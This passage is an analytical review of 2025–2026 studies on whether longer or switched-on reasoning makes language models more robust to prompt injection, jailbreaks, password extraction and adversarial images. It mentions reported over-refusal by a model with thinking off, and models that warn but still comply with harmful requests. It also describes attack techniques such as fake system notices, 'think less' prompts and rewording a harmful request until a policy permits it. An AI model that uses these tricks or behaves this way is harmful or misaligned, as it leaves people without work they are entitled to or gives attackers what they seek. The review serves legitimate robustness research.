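Of the 251 prompt injection test cases, 196 were direct, with the hostile instruction in the user's own message, and 55 were indirect, with the instruction hidden in other material. Direct attacks succeeded 31 times against Llama 3.3 and 66 times against R1-70b. Indirect attacks succeeded 32 times against each. The distilled model, R1-70b, was therefore no better or worse than Llama 3.3 at ignoring hidden instructions, although one might expect reasoning to help with such a simple rule.

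In *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts*, Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2025) at the telecoms company China Unicom tested all six distilled models in Chinese. They used multiple-choice questions about recognising risky content and a separate set of questions that a model should refuse. On average, the distilled models were slightly less accurate than their counterparts at recognising risks (74% against 76%), with the most consistent losses on discrimination. But they gave harmful responses less often, at an average rate of 3.1% against 5.6%.

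Only one of these six comparisons shows the same model before and after distillation. Zhang and colleagues compared each distilled model with a version that its original developer had trained as an assistant. According to DeepSeek's R1 paper, the 70-billion-parameter model started from such a version, but the other five started from networks without that training, so their comparisons have the same flaw as the one between R1 and V3. For the 70-billion-parameter pair, accuracy at recognising risks fell from 87.4% to 82.6%, but the rate of harmful responses also fell, from 6.9% to 3.5%. Zhou and colleagues tested the same pair in English, again with mixed results.

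Zhou and colleagues cite earlier research showing that fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety training even when the new examples are harmless. R1-70b's losses might therefore come from the fine-tuning rather than from reasoning. A proper control would be the same Llama model fine-tuned on the same questions and answers without the reasoning traces. OpenAI's ablation lacks a similar control.

Reasoning doesn't seem to prevent a model from learning to refuse. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned R1 and its distilled models on about 50,000 examples that mixed safety instructions with worked reasoning. The models' refusal rate on risky questions rose by 18 percentage points, without a notable loss of reasoning ability.

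## Experiments that vary how long the model reasons

The main weakness of comparisons between models is that differences in safety training could explain the results. Experiments can avoid this problem by varying how long one model reasons while keeping its weights and the test prompts the same. However, they compare longer reasoning with shorter reasoning, not reasoning with no reasoning. Three teams published such experiments in 2025, and their main results seem to conflict.

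### OpenAI's tests of o1-preview and o1-mini

In January 2025, OpenAI published tests in which researchers asked o1-preview and o1-mini for different levels of reasoning effort and measured how much computation the models used. They also varied the attacker's effort, measured by the length of the attacker's text, the number of tries, the number of optimisation steps or the number of instructions planted in a web page, depending on the attack. They didn't train the models to resist the attacks and, except in the image tests, didn't add special warnings to the prompts. The attack success rate was the share of responses that gave the attacker the intended result.

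Many of the tests used mathematics, where it is easy to check whether an attack succeeded. The prompt contained an instruction to ignore any text between two tags, then the tagged text, which the attacker controlled, and then a problem such as 72 × 77. (The paper describes sums and products of two-digit numbers, but some captions refer to four-digit numbers.) The attacker tried to make the model answer 42, add 1 to the correct answer, or multiply the correct answer by 7.

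One attack filled the space between the tags with example problems answered the way the attacker wanted, to get the model to continue the pattern. More examples made the attack more successful, but for any fixed number of examples, the success rate fell towards zero as the model reasoned for longer. A published trace shows how this can happen. The attacker wanted the answer 42, and the model wrote that the examples pointed to 42. It then went back to the rule about the tags and correctly calculated 66 × 53 as 3,498.

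The exception to this pattern was the attack that asked for seven times the correct answer. The attack's success rate rose at first as the model reasoned longer, because obeying it takes some computation, and then fell.

In a second, adaptive attack, a program built around a smaller reasoning model had up to 25 tries, and after each failure it received a description of how the target model had responded. Its attempts included a fake system notice that an error had temporarily set all answers to 42, a redefinition of "ignore" to mean "override", and a count from 1 to 41. This attack also succeeded less often when the target model used more computation.

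However, the graphs for this attack may overstate the benefit. Their horizontal axis shows the computation the model used during a sequence of tries, which ended at the first success or after 25 failures. If this is a total, as the wording suggests, a failed attack would appear at a high level of computation partly because it involved more tries. The results for the attack with repeated examples don't have this problem.

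OpenAI's strongest attack used soft tokens, which require full access to the network. With enough of them and no limit on their size, the attack succeeded almost every time, so the researchers also tested soft tokens no larger than the numbers that represent ordinary words. More reasoning helped in nearly all the tasks, but enough of these limited soft tokens still worked well at the longest reasoning tested. The model did worst when the problem was hard and the attacker's goal was easy. In one successful attack, the model answered 42 even though its trace contained a correct solution, a statement that the text between the tags should play no part, and the conclusion that the answer was 259.

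In the test closest to everyday use, the model received a factual question and a web page containing both the answer and planted instructions to output the word "COMPROMISED". With more reasoning, the attack success rate fell to zero in most settings. In a variant, the model read a series of web results, the last of which contained the planted instructions. The rate approached zero once computation passed a certain level, and raising the number of instructions from 1 to 256 made little difference. The instructions did not adapt to the model's responses, so the results are weaker evidence of robustness against a determined attacker.

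### Harmful requests in the same study

OpenAI got mixed results on harmful requests. Against the 35 fixed jailbreak techniques in StrongREJECT, the models' safety scores rose almost steadily with more computation. When the attacker filled the prompt with examples of a model complying, fewer than 5% of attacks succeeded, which left little room for improvement. The researchers also put requests into the past tense, such as asking how people had plagiarised academic work in previous years. Up to 25% of these attacks succeeded, and longer reasoning did not seem to help.

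The researchers read the responses and found that many were not clearly harmful. The answer about plagiarism described copying without attribution and paraphrasing without citation, then recommended academic integrity. The automatic grader marked it as a failure.

The adaptive program did even better, succeeding within a few tries at every level of reasoning. It rewrote one question, about hiding a suicide plan from crisis helplines, as a request for an educational comparison of online privacy tools. OpenAI's policies allow a model to answer the rewritten question, but the grader judged the answer against the original. OpenAI therefore attributes the result to a mismatch between the grader and its policies rather than a failure of robustness.

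This explains most of the difference between the two kinds of task. No rewording changes the correct answer to 72 × 77, so every success for the attacker is a mistake that more reasoning might prevent. An attacker with a harmful request can reword it until the rules permit an answer, and more reasoning won't stop the model from giving that answer. OpenAI's explanation does not make the result harmless, because the attacker still gains something if the answer to the reworded request helps with the original purpose.

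OpenAI also had forty people try to get erotic, illegal, extremist or self-harm content from o1-preview at five levels of reasoning, without knowing which level they were attacking. They continued until they had 20 successful prompts for each level. OpenAI then tested each level on the 80 prompts that had worked on the other four.

| Measure | Level 1 (lowest) | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 (highest) |
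|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average attempts per successful attack | 11.0 | 16.8 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 22.6 |
| Success rate of prompts from other levels | 36% | 30% | 21% | 20% | 19% |

People needed about twice as many attempts at level 5, the highest, as at level 1, the lowest. The three middle levels are too close to rank, because an average over 20 successes has a standard error of about a fifth of its value, even if the attempts are independent. The bottom row slightly favours level 5 because the two levels shared only 60 prompts. The other 20 prompts used on level 1 had already succeeded against level 5, while the other 20 used on level 5 only needed to have succeeded against level 1.

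Since the attackers were adaptive and did not know the level, this is probably the study's best evidence that longer reasoning helps against people seeking harmful content. The benefit is much smaller than in the arithmetic tests, and at the highest level attackers still succeeded about once in 23 attempts.

### Too little reasoning and unproductive reasoning

If robustness depends on reasoning, an attacker can try to cut the reasoning short. OpenAI tested a "think less" prompt together with 64 examples of the response the attacker wanted. The prompt greatly reduced the computation that o1-mini used and made the attack more effective. o1-preview resisted it better, although OpenAI points out that another prompt might work. Developers can at least monitor for unusually short reasoning. OpenAI also checked whether its other attacks had worked by shortening the reasoning, and in most cases they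 had not.

At every requested level of reasoning except the lowest, attacks were more successful on average in the 5% of cases where the model used the most computation than in cases where it used a median amount. OpenAI calls this "nerd sniping" and describes the model as trapped in unproductive loops, which an attacker might learn to cause.

This doesn't contradict the main result. Researchers set the level of effort, so they could observe the effect of raising it. The unusually long traces within a level were the model's response to particular prompts, and a confusing prompt could cause both a long trace and a wrong answer. Still, a long trace doesn't guarantee that the model has handled an attack well.

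OpenAI leaves open whether the attack success rate would approach zero in all settings, since it tested a limited range of tasks and amounts of computation.

### Budget forcing on open models

OpenAI gave few details of how it made o1 reason for longer. In July 2025, Wu and colleagues ran similar tests on 12 open models, including distilled R1 models, Alibaba's Qwen3 and QwQ-32B, and Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning. They say the models range from 7 to 32 billion parameters, though the smallest one they list has 8 billion.

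Wu and colleagues controlled the length of the trace with budget forcing, a method another team had published earlier that year. The researcher sets a budget in tokens. When the trace reaches it, a program inserts the marker that ends the reasoning stage, followed by "Final Answer:", and the model has to answer from what it has written so far. If the model tries to stop sooner, the program replaces the marker with "Wait" so that the model continues. Wu and colleagues used budgets from 100 to 16,000 tokens. A model that would normally write 900 tokens about a request has to stop early at the lowest budget and continue long after reaching a conclusion at the highest.

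The shortest and longest reasoning budgets are both artificial. A model trained to reason briefly might use 100 tokens better than one that is interrupted mid-thought, so some of the improvement with larger budgets may come from letting the model finish its reasoning.

The researchers used three sets of prompts:

- For prompt injection, 500 prompts combined a task with a passage of text and an unrelated question hidden in the passage. One asked the model to interpret a law on accounting fraud, and the description of the law ended with a request to say what a book is mainly made of. A robust model ignores the question.
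- For secret extraction, 570 prompts contained a password and a user's attempt to obtain it. In one, the model played a bank's security robot, and the user asked it to convert its instructions into computer code. A robust model doesn't reveal the exact password.
- For harmful requests, 450 plain requests covered 45 categories, from personal insults to malware. GPT-4o-mini judged whether the model refused.

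Wu and colleagues first scored only the final answer. As the reasoning budget rose from 100 to 16,000 tokens, QwQ-32B's resistance to prompt injection rose from about 35% to about 75%, and its resistance to secret extraction rose from about 60% to 80%. Most of the other models also improved on these tests. The refusal rate for harmful requests barely changed. Qwen3-8B, for example, refused about 70% at every budget.

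The prompts in the first two tests told the model not to follow instructions in the data, or not to reveal passwords. Wu and colleagues think that a larger reasoning budget gave the models more chance to notice and apply these rules, and that harmful requests are too ambiguous for extra reasoning to help much. But the harmful requests also came without a written rule, so the ambiguity and the missing rule could each explain the result. Adding a clear policy to those prompts would show which of them matters.

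Wu and colleagues say their flat result is consistent with OpenAI's. It matches OpenAI's results for reworded requests, but not those for fixed jailbreaks or human attackers, where more reasoning helped. Wu and colleagues tested undisguised requests, so a model had less to gain from reasoning longer.

### When the reasoning trace counts

In a second analysis, Wu and colleagues scored only the reasoning trace and counted a test as a failure if the trace contained the forbidden material. In the example about the law, a model that wrote "paper" while reasoning would presumably fail, even if its answer dealt only with the law.

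With this scoring, larger budgets made every kind of result worse. For the 14-billion-parameter distilled model, R1-Qwen-14B, resistance to prompt injection fell from about 90% at 100 tokens to under 20% at 16,000, and resistance to secret extraction fell by about 60 percentage points. The models' scores on harmful requests fell by 20 to 40 points. Some decline is unavoidable because a longer trace gives the model more chances to slip, but that alone did not determine how large the declines would be.

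Wu and colleagues acknowledge that a failure in the reasoning trace does real harm only when the attacker wanted the disclosure itself. The largest drop in robustness, on prompt injection, is therefore the least worrying. When a model holds secrets, a service that displays its traces could easily lose more from longer reasoning than it gains from better answers.

Hiding the trace doesn't help if the model can act while it reasons. Wu and colleagues told models that they could call tools from within the trace, then gave them material containing instructions to make an unwanted call. Phi-4-reasoning avoided such calls 100% of the time with a budget of 100 tokens, but only about 87% of the time with 8,000. The tools were simulated, and a model with only 100 tokens has little room to call anything, so the experiment demonstrates the risk but doesn't measure it in real products. Wu and colleagues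 used fairly simple attacks throughout, and attacks designed to draw material into the trace might do more damage.

### The RICH hypothesis

More reasoning helped much less in OpenAI's image tests than in its text tests. One image test used Attack-Bard, a set of 200 pictures with slight pixel changes optimised to fool Google's Bard. Even with the most reasoning tested, attacks on a version of o1 that accepts images succeeded 39% of the time, down from 46%, according to *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (McDonald, Lei and colleagues, 2025), which tries to explain why the benefit was smaller for images.

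*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (ICLR 2026) proposes the "Robustness from Inference Compute Hypothesis" (RICH), which holds that extra computation at inference time helps more when the model's training data resembles the components of the attacked input. For example, a model can't apply a rule such as "ignore small distortions" if it can't make sense of the distorted picture. Training on attacked pictures helps the model understand them, and it can then use extra computation to apply the rule. Models that are already robust should therefore gain the most.

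In one example, McDonald and colleagues had three image models describe an attacked picture of an American coot, a black water bird. They then asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet to identify the subject from each description, with low and high reasoning effort. The model that wasn't trained on attacked images described an abstract picture of a person swimming, and Claude chose "seashore" at both effort levels. The model trained most on attacked images described a black bird, possibly a duck, and Claude chose the wrong bird with low effort and the American coot with high effort.

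The main experiment used white-box attacks, in which the attacker has full access to the network and adjusts the pixels step by step to make a chosen answer more probable. In one case, the model had to name the shape of a ball in a photograph, and the attacker wanted the answer "Cube". The prompt told the model to trust an accompanying text if it conflicted with the picture. The text, "A round soccer ball sits in the grass", appeared between zero and five times. The table gives the number of steps before the attack succeeded, averaged over 12 combinations of picture and question. A large attack could change each colour value by up to 64 on a scale of 255, and a small one by up to 16.

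| Model | Training on attacked images | Large attack, no text | Large attack, text five times | Small attack, no text | Small attack, text five times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-v1.5 | None | 6.2 | 7.4 | 5.7 | 7.0 |
| FARE-LLaVA-v1.5 | Light | 6.7 | 9.2 | 18.8 | 27.2 |
| Delta2-LLaVA-v1.5 | Extensive | 25.4 | 63.2 | No success in 100 steps | No success in 100 steps |

The extra text barely protected the first model but made the third much harder to attack. The second model benefited more from the extra text when the attack was small, which left the attacked images closer to those it was trained on. Both results fit the hypothesis.

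However, these models don't write a reasoning trace, and the extra computation comes from reading a longer prompt rather than from reasoning for longer. The text also contains the correct answer, so the first copy supplies information as well as computation. For the third model, that copy alone raised the average from 25.4 steps to 50.8, about two-thirds of the total gain. In a control with one picture, random text in place of the sentence helped less, and did so less consistently.

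McDonald and colleagues also tested an image containing text intended as a prompt injection. When the researchers began the model's answer with an accurate description of the image, telling the model to ignore the text made the attacker's target sentence much less probable for the third model, but not for the first. Without that description, the instruction made none of the three models more robust.

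Next, McDonald and colleagues asked models to classify the Attack-Bard pictures with and without a chain of thought. The chain of thought raised accuracy on attacked pictures from 38% to 44.5% for the first model, from 56% to 65.5% for the second and from 62% to 73% for the third. They count only the last two gains as statistically significant, at a strict threshold of 1%. The gains for the first two models, 6.5 and 9.5 points, differ by only six pictures out of 200, so the comparison is weak evidence that the more robust model benefits more.

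A comparison with the unaltered pictures is more persuasive. With a chain of thought, the first model gained 12.5 points on unaltered pictures and 6.5 on attacked ones, while the other two gained about the same on both kinds. Size doesn't seem to explain the difference, because two much larger models (72 and 90 billion parameters) that weren't trained on attacked images also gained less on the attacked pictures.

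The test most relevant to o1 and R1 used InternVL 3.5 gpt-oss 20B, an image model trained by reinforcement learning to reason. McDonald and colleagues used budget forcing to make it write up to thousands of tokens about each image. Longer reasoning did little for its accuracy on attacked images at first, but improved it significantly after they fine-tuned the model's image-processing component on such images.

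The most robust models do not always gain the most from longer reasoning. In an appendix, McDonald and colleagues report that some versions of the fine-tuning made the model more accurate on attacked pictures from the outset, but less accurate on ordinary ones. Models trained this way gained less from longer reasoning, and the paper suggests this is because the training had already achieved most of the available improvement. A model may therefore need some robustness to benefit from longer reasoning, but have less to gain once it is very robust.

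### How the three studies fit together

The table groups the results by whether an attacker could see the trace and by what the model had to start with. "Hidden" means only the final answer counted.

| Task | Starting point | Trace | Effect of more computation | Study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic with text to ignore | Clear rule in the prompt | Hidden | Attack success falls towards zero | OpenAI |
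| Planted questions | Clear rule in the prompt | Hidden | More resistance (QwQ-32B: 35% to 75%) | Wu and colleagues |
| Planted questions | Clear rule in the prompt | Visible | Less resistance (R1-Qwen-14B: 90% to under 20%) | Wu and colleagues |
| Keeping a password secret | Clear rule in the prompt | Hidden | More resistance (QwQ-32B: 60% to 80%) | Wu and colleagues |
| Keeping a password secret | Clear rule in the prompt | Visible | Less resistance (R1-Qwen-14B: down about 60 points) | Wu and colleagues |
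| Plain harmful requests | Safety training only | Hidden | Little change | Wu and colleagues |
| Plain harmful requests | Safety training only | Visible | Less resistance (down 20 to 40 points) | Wu and colleagues |
| Harmful requests, adaptive attacks | Safety training only | Hidden | Little change against a program, about twice the attempts for people | OpenAI |
| White-box attacks on images | No training on attacked images | None | Attack takes 7.4 steps instead of 6.2 | McDonald and colleagues |
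| White-box attacks on images | Extensive training on attacked images | None | Attack takes 63.2 steps instead of 25.4 | McDonald and colleagues |

OpenAI's results agree fairly well with those of Wu and colleagues when both teams score final answers. The reversal comes from scoring the reasoning trace, which OpenAI did not do.

RICH seems to conflict with OpenAI's arithmetic results, because o1 became almost immune to those attacks without being trained against them. But the attacks used ordinary words, which the model had seen in enormous quantities. Altered pixels and soft tokens are unlike anything in normal training, and more reasoning helped less against both.

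The hypothesis fits the results on harmful requests less well. Two of Wu and colleagues' 12 models were distilled R1 models with additional safety training. If prior robustness were enough to make longer reasoning useful, these two should have improved, but refusal rates hardly changed for any of the models. These two may already have refused so often that they had little room to improve.

### Tests published in 2026

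Longer reasoning can help a model respond safely to harmful requests when the harm is hard to see. In *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026) split each harmful request into fragments, none of which stated the whole aim, and asked the model to describe the procedure they implied. The model had to combine the fragments to recognise that the request was harmful. An automatic judge scored how well each response fulfilled the request on a five-point scale, and only responses with the highest score counted as unsafe, so some partly helpful answers were counted as safe.

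They tested gpt-oss-120b, one of OpenAI's open-weight models, at three levels of effort. When the prompt contained only the fragments and the question, 72% of responses were safe at low effort, 91% at medium and 92% at high. When the fragments were scattered through 64,000 tokens of unrelated text from books, the figures were 12%, 40% and 63%. Across all lengths, the averages were 64.6% at medium effort and 80.4% at high effort. (The average given for low effort, 27.0%, can't be right if the other figures are, because even a score of zero at the one remaining length would give 28%.)

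Fu and colleagues also read the traces of the smaller gpt-oss-20b, using prompts with 16,000 tokens of text. At low reasoning effort, the model combined the fragments but failed to recognise the result as harmful in 73% of cases. This fell to 22% at medium effort and 13% at high effort. In a further 20%, 18% and 10% of cases at the same three levels, the model gave a warning but complied.

This result is compatible with Wu and colleagues' flat result. The harm in a plainly worded request doesn't have to be pieced together, so extra reasoning steps add little. When recognising the harm takes several steps, a model that reasons only briefly may not complete them, as the theory about dependent steps of computation predicts. However, the benefit levelled off with more effort, and many responses to the longest prompts were still unsafe at high effort.

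A test from September 2026 is less encouraging about prompt injection. In *Climbing the Hill*, Yin, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained an attacker model with reinforcement learning and ran it against OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Terra in 560 test cases built on 60 simulated agent tasks.

| Reasoning effort | Success rate per attempt | Test cases with a success within ten attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 19.4% | 48.4% |
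| Medium | 18.3% | 45.0% |
| High | 17.6% | 43.6% |

Each increase in effort helped, but only slightly. The attacker's successes were concentrated in certain test cases. If every attempt at high effort had an independent 17.6% chance of success, the attacker would have succeeded within ten attempts in about 86% of test cases, rather than the observed 44%.

In OpenAI's web-page test of January 2025, by contrast, more reasoning reduced attack success to zero in most settings. The models and tasks were different, and GPT-5.6-Terra may already reason enough at low effort to get most of the benefit. The planted instructions in OpenAI's test also did not adapt, whereas Yin and colleagues trained their attacker on what had worked. Such an attacker could find wordings that a model still accepts after longer reasoning.

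## Experiments that switch reasoning on and off in the same model

Researchers can test what the reasoning stage itself does by switching it off, whereas budget forcing and effort settings change how long the reasoning is. Some newer models, such as Alibaba's Qwen3 and Anthropic's Claude, can either write a reasoning trace first, which their developers call "thinking", or answer immediately. Researchers compare the same model's responses to the same prompts in both modes. Reasoning greatly increased robustness in some of these tests and greatly reduced it in others, and for one model the direction of the effect changed with the task.

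### What the switch holds constant

In *SafeChain*, Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2025) first compared R1-70b with the Llama 3.3 model that DeepSeek fine-tuned to make it. GPT-4o judged Llama 3.3 the safer of the two in 45.7% of 350 pairs of responses, and R1-70b in 32.3%. As with other comparisons of this pair, the cause could be the reasoning stage or the fine-tuning. The team then made R1 and its distilled models answer without reasoning. Each model's weights stay the same, so fine-tuning can't explain a difference between its runs with and without reasoning.

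The main factor these experiments don't control for is how the developer trained each mode. Suppose a developer trains a model on 50,000 examples of refusals without a reasoning trace and 2,000 with one. The model would probably refuse more reliably with thinking off, and a test would show that thinking makes it less safe. More training examples with traces might remove the gap. Users can therefore learn from such a test which setting of a particular model is safer, but not how reasoning would affect a model trained equally in both modes.

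Switching thinking off also doesn't stop a model from working through a problem in its answer. An agent, for example, can write notes to itself between tool calls. Because the model can reason in both modes, a test that finds no difference between them is only weak evidence that reasoning has no effect.

### Harmful requests

Jiang and colleagues tested the R1 models in four conditions:

- In the default condition, the model reasoned for as long as it normally would.
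- In ZeroThink, the researchers started the response with an empty reasoning stage, so the model had to answer immediately.
- In LessThink, they supplied a one-sentence trace in which the model concludes that it can answer without much thought.
- In MoreThink, they used budget forcing to keep the model reasoning until it had tried to stop ten times or the trace had reached 10,000 tokens.

The harmful requests in the study came from StrongREJECT and from WildJailbreak, a collection of jailbreaks that language models wrote using tactics from real conversations. The attacks were static. Llama Guard judged the responses and agreed with human reviewers on 88% of a sample.

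All three altered conditions made the models safer than the default, whether they reduced or increased the reasoning, and ZeroThink made them safest. Safety therefore didn't rise or fall steadily with reasoning length.

Jiang and colleagues explain the results at the two extremes of reasoning length separately. With no reasoning stage, a model can't write an unsafe trace that leads to an unsafe answer, and it falls back on what they call its safety instinct. With a very long reasoning stage, it has room to revise a plan that would have led to an unsafe answer. Both explanations are plausible, but the study tested neither. If both are right, much of the harm happens early in the trace, when the model is planning how to comply, and much of the correction happens late.

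The scoring may have favoured ZeroThink. The study's general metrics cover the trace and the answer together, and 22.4% of the models' responses to StrongREJECT, but only 8.1% of those to WildJailbreak, had an unsafe trace and a safe answer. If the researchers scored the ZeroThink runs in the same way, removing the trace would have turned those responses from unsafe to safe without improving any of the answers. The scoring can't explain the improvement with MoreThink, which makes the trace longer.

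In the same breakdown, only 1.7% of responses on StrongREJECT combined a safe trace with an unsafe answer, while 34.8% were unsafe in both parts. A safe trace was therefore a fairly reliable sign of a safe answer, but about two in five unsafe traces were also followed by a safe answer.

The MoreThink result is hard to reconcile with the budget-forcing experiments of Wu and colleagues, in which longer reasoning barely changed how often models refused plain harmful requests and made the reasoning traces less safe. The two teams used different prompts. Wu and colleagues also counted refusals, while Jiang and colleagues assessed whether responses were safe, which a response can be without being a refusal. The baselines differed too, since Wu and colleagues started from traces of 100 tokens and Jiang and colleagues compared MoreThink with the models' usual reasoning length.

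Jiang and colleagues also found that unsafe responses tended to be longer than safe ones. This may be because explaining how to do something harmful usually takes more words than refusing, and not because long reasoning leads to unsafe answers. MoreThink was a direct test of the effect of length, and it made the models safer.

ZeroThink removes the reasoning that makes the model useful, and MoreThink takes a lot of computation, so neither is a practical fix. The team therefore built a set of safety training examples with long reasoning traces, also called SafeChain. Fine-tuning on it made two models safer and preserved their performance on six math and programming tests.

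DeepSeek trained R1 to reason before answering, so an empty reasoning stage is an unusual input for it. A model trained to answer both with and without reasoning makes a fairer test. *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* tested two small models of this kind, Qwen3-8B and Huawei's Pangu-Embedded-7B. The researchers used 520 harmful instructions from the public AdvBench set, first as plain requests and then combined with six fixed jailbreaks. In one jailbreak, the model had to play an amoral character, and in another it had to begin its answer by agreeing.

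Both models did worse with thinking on. Under the jailbreaks, 52.0% of Qwen3-8B's responses were safe with thinking and 75.6% without. For Pangu, the figures were 42.1% and 84.3%. On the plain requests, Qwen3-8B was almost as safe with thinking (97.3%) as without (99.0%), but Pangu fell to 75.0% from 99.8%. (The paper's discussion places the jailbreak result for Qwen3-8B next to the plain-request result for Pangu, which makes the two look like results of the same test.)

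Part of Pangu's drop on plain requests may come from the scoring. With thinking on, the judge counted 86.2% of its responses as refusals but only 75.0% as safe, so at least 11% of responses were counted as both refusals and unsafe. This could happen if the judge read the trace and found harmful details there, or if the model refused and then helped anyway. The paper doesn't specify whether the judge saw the trace. The gap between the modes is 13 percentage points when measured by refusals alone, instead of 25.

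Qwen3-8B was safer in both modes when the prompt included an instruction describing it as a safe assistant that should refuse harmful requests politely but firmly. Under the jailbreaks, safe responses rose to 90.8% with thinking and 98.8% without. The gap between the modes shrank from 24 points to 8, but the ratio of their unsafe responses grew. Unsafe responses were about twice as common in thinking mode as in non-thinking mode before the instruction was added, and almost eight times as common afterward (9.2% against 1.2%).

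This is consistent with the finding that longer reasoning helps when the prompt contains a clear rule, because an instruction to refuse harmful requests doesn't specify which requests are harmful.

The researchers then added three examples of an assistant refusing a harmful request. Safe responses fell from 90.8% to 77.6% with thinking on, and from 98.8% to 96.9% with thinking off.

A mode that refuses more often may just be more cautious about everything. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 reports that employees who tried the model complained of over-refusal, especially with thinking disabled. This feedback is informal, but it is a reason to test harmless requests in both modes too. Results on Qwen3-8B suggest that the two modes differ in more than caution. When the researchers combined the jailbreaks with the over-refusal test XSTest, thinking lowered the refusal rate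 from 42.8% to 34.5%, but also lowered the share of safe responses from 75.3% to 60.1%.

Both models are small, with 8 and 7 billion parameters, and the attacks were static, so the results may not apply to larger models with more safety training. Anthropic tested its Opus and Sonnet models on harmful computer tasks, such as collecting data on private individuals, with reasoning on and off. It published only the average of the two modes, so its cards can't be used to determine how reasoning affected the results.

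### Models that detect attacks

Companies often place a second model in front of a chatbot to catch jailbreaks and prompt injections, and this detector only has to classify the prompt. In a 2026 test, reasoning did not improve any of the detectors, although recognising an attack sounds like a task that would benefit from it.

The test comes from *Prompt Attack Detection with LLM-as-a-Judge and Mixture-of-Models* (Le, Goh and Tang, 2026). The researchers work at GovTech, Singapore's government technology agency, which uses a detector of this kind to protect public service chatbots. Of the 929 prompts, 770 were harmless ones from real users, some of them legitimate commands that look like attacks, such as an order to restore the previous version of a document. A program generated the other 159 by rewriting attacks against chatbots until they worked. It did not adapt them to the detectors, so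 the detectors faced static attacks.

The researchers scored each detector with F1, a measure between 0 and 1 that falls when the detector misses attacks or raises false alarms. The best detector with thinking off, OpenAI's GPT-5.1, scored 0.871. Its published precision and recall imply that it caught 125 of the 159 attacks and wrongly flagged three harmless prompts.

The detectors did worse with thinking on in every case. The researchers gave Gemini and Claude models a reasoning budget of 1,024 tokens and set the GPT models to low effort, so more reasoning might have had a different effect. They also reported only F1 for this comparison, so it is unclear whether thinking made the detectors miss more attacks or raise more false alarms.

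The detectors reasoned even with thinking off, because the prompt told them to disregard any fictional or academic framing, classify the underlying request, rate its potential harm, and argue against their own draft verdict before giving a final one. The experiment therefore tested whether a hidden reasoning stage helps a model that also writes out its reasoning in the answer. Le and colleagues suggest that when instructions are this explicit, more reasoning adds complexity without improving the classification.

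Another of their comparisons suggests that the written steps themselves help. They tried a prompt from an OpenAI software library that asks the model for a verdict directly, with or without an explanation. Their step-by-step prompt scored higher on every model they tested. But only their prompt describes the categories of attack in detail, so some of the improvement may come from better instructions.

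### Prompt injection of agents

The most detailed on/off results for agents come from Anthropic. The Sonnet 5 card of June 2026 and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, give attack success rates with and without thinking for four models: Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.8, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5. Both cards count the share of attempts that succeeded and the number of scenarios with at least one success. Anthropic ran three separate tests:

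- In the coding test, the attacker had 200 attempts at each of 40 scenarios. It was Shade, a tool from Gray Swan that combines automated search, reinforcement learning and human input to improve its attacks. Shade optimised its attacks against earlier models, and Anthropic then used them on newer ones.
- In the computer-use test, the model operated a graphical interface. Shade again had 200 attempts per scenario, but there were only 14 scenarios, and it optimised its attacks directly against them.
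- In the browser test, professional testers supplied the attacks, and the attacker had ten attempts in each of 129 web environments. Anthropic describes this test as adaptive too.

The tests use different scenarios, attackers and numbers of attempts, so rates can be compared only between the two modes within the same test. All the rates in the next four paragraphs are for models without external safeguards.

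In the coding test, thinking made the two older models much harder to attack. Against Opus 4.8, 7.0% of attempts succeeded with thinking and 17.4% without, and Shade succeeded at least once in 23 of the 40 scenarios with thinking and 38 without. Against Sonnet 4.6, the rates were 12.7% and 45.3%. However, Shade had trained on Sonnet 4.6, among other models, which Anthropic warns raises its rate. If Shade trained mainly against one mode, that could also have widened the gap between them. For Sonnet 5 and Opus 5, all the rates were below 0.6%, with no clear difference between modes.

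In the browser test, Opus 4.8 was safer with thinking off. Attackers succeeded in 31.5% of attempts with thinking and 17.8% without, and in 81 of the 129 environments with thinking and 60 without. Sonnet 4.6 was weak in both modes, with attackers succeeding in 50.7% and 47.3% of attempts and in 98 and 99 environments. Sonnet 5's rates of 0.93% and 1.01% differed by a single attempt out of 1,290. Opus 5 did slightly better with thinking, at 3.7% compared with 4.3% without.

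The computer-use results are harder to interpret because there were so few scenarios. Sonnet 5 looked better with thinking: 2.3% of attack attempts succeeded, compared with 6.0% without it, but the number of scenarios with a successful attack only fell from seven to four. Opus 4.8 looked slightly worse with thinking by attempts (7.1% against 6.2%) and slightly better by scenarios (seven against nine). In each mode, all the successful attacks on Opus 5 came in one scenario.

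Opus 4.8 is the most informative case because thinking reduced the success rate of attacks by 60% in one test and raised it by 77% in another. Weaker training for one mode can't fully explain this, because that mode should then have done worse in both tests. The effect of thinking must also have depended on the task or the attacks.

Anthropic doesn't explain the reversal. The browser testers may have developed their attacks against models with thinking on, which would make the attacks more effective in that mode. Or the attacks may have given the model reasons to comply, which could be more persuasive to a model that reasons about its instructions. The published figures are consistent with both explanations. One way to test them would be to develop attacks against models with thinking off, then compare how well those attacks work in each mode.

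The attacks' success rate depended far more on the model than on whether thinking was on. With thinking off, the rate in the browser test fell from 47.3% for Sonnet 4.6 to 1.0% for its successor, Sonnet 5. A model can therefore resist nearly all of these attacks without a reasoning stage. Training Sonnet 5 to reason may still have contributed to this resistance by changing how the model behaves when it answers immediately.

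Greater capability did not guarantee resistance either. With thinking on, 29.7% of browser attacks succeeded against Claude Mythos 5, compared with 0.93% against Sonnet 5, a less capable model. Anthropic did not report results for Mythos 5 with thinking off.

### Safeguards and a reported rate of zero

The browser results for Opus 4.8 first appeared in May 2026. The news site VentureBeat reported a rate of 31.5% with thinking on and no safeguards, and wrote that with thinking off the rate "drops to zero across all 129 environments". Together, the two figures suggest that switching off thinking solved the problem.

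The zero rate with thinking off came from tests with safeguards on. VentureBeat mentions it immediately after reporting that safeguards lowered the rate with thinking to 0.5%. The later cards confirm this reading, since they give a rate of 17.8% for Opus 4.8 with thinking off and no safeguards. With safeguards on, the rate was therefore 0.5% with thinking and zero without, a difference of about six successful attempts in 1,290. With the newer safeguards Anthropic then introduced, the rate was 0.08% in both modes, or one successful attempt in each.

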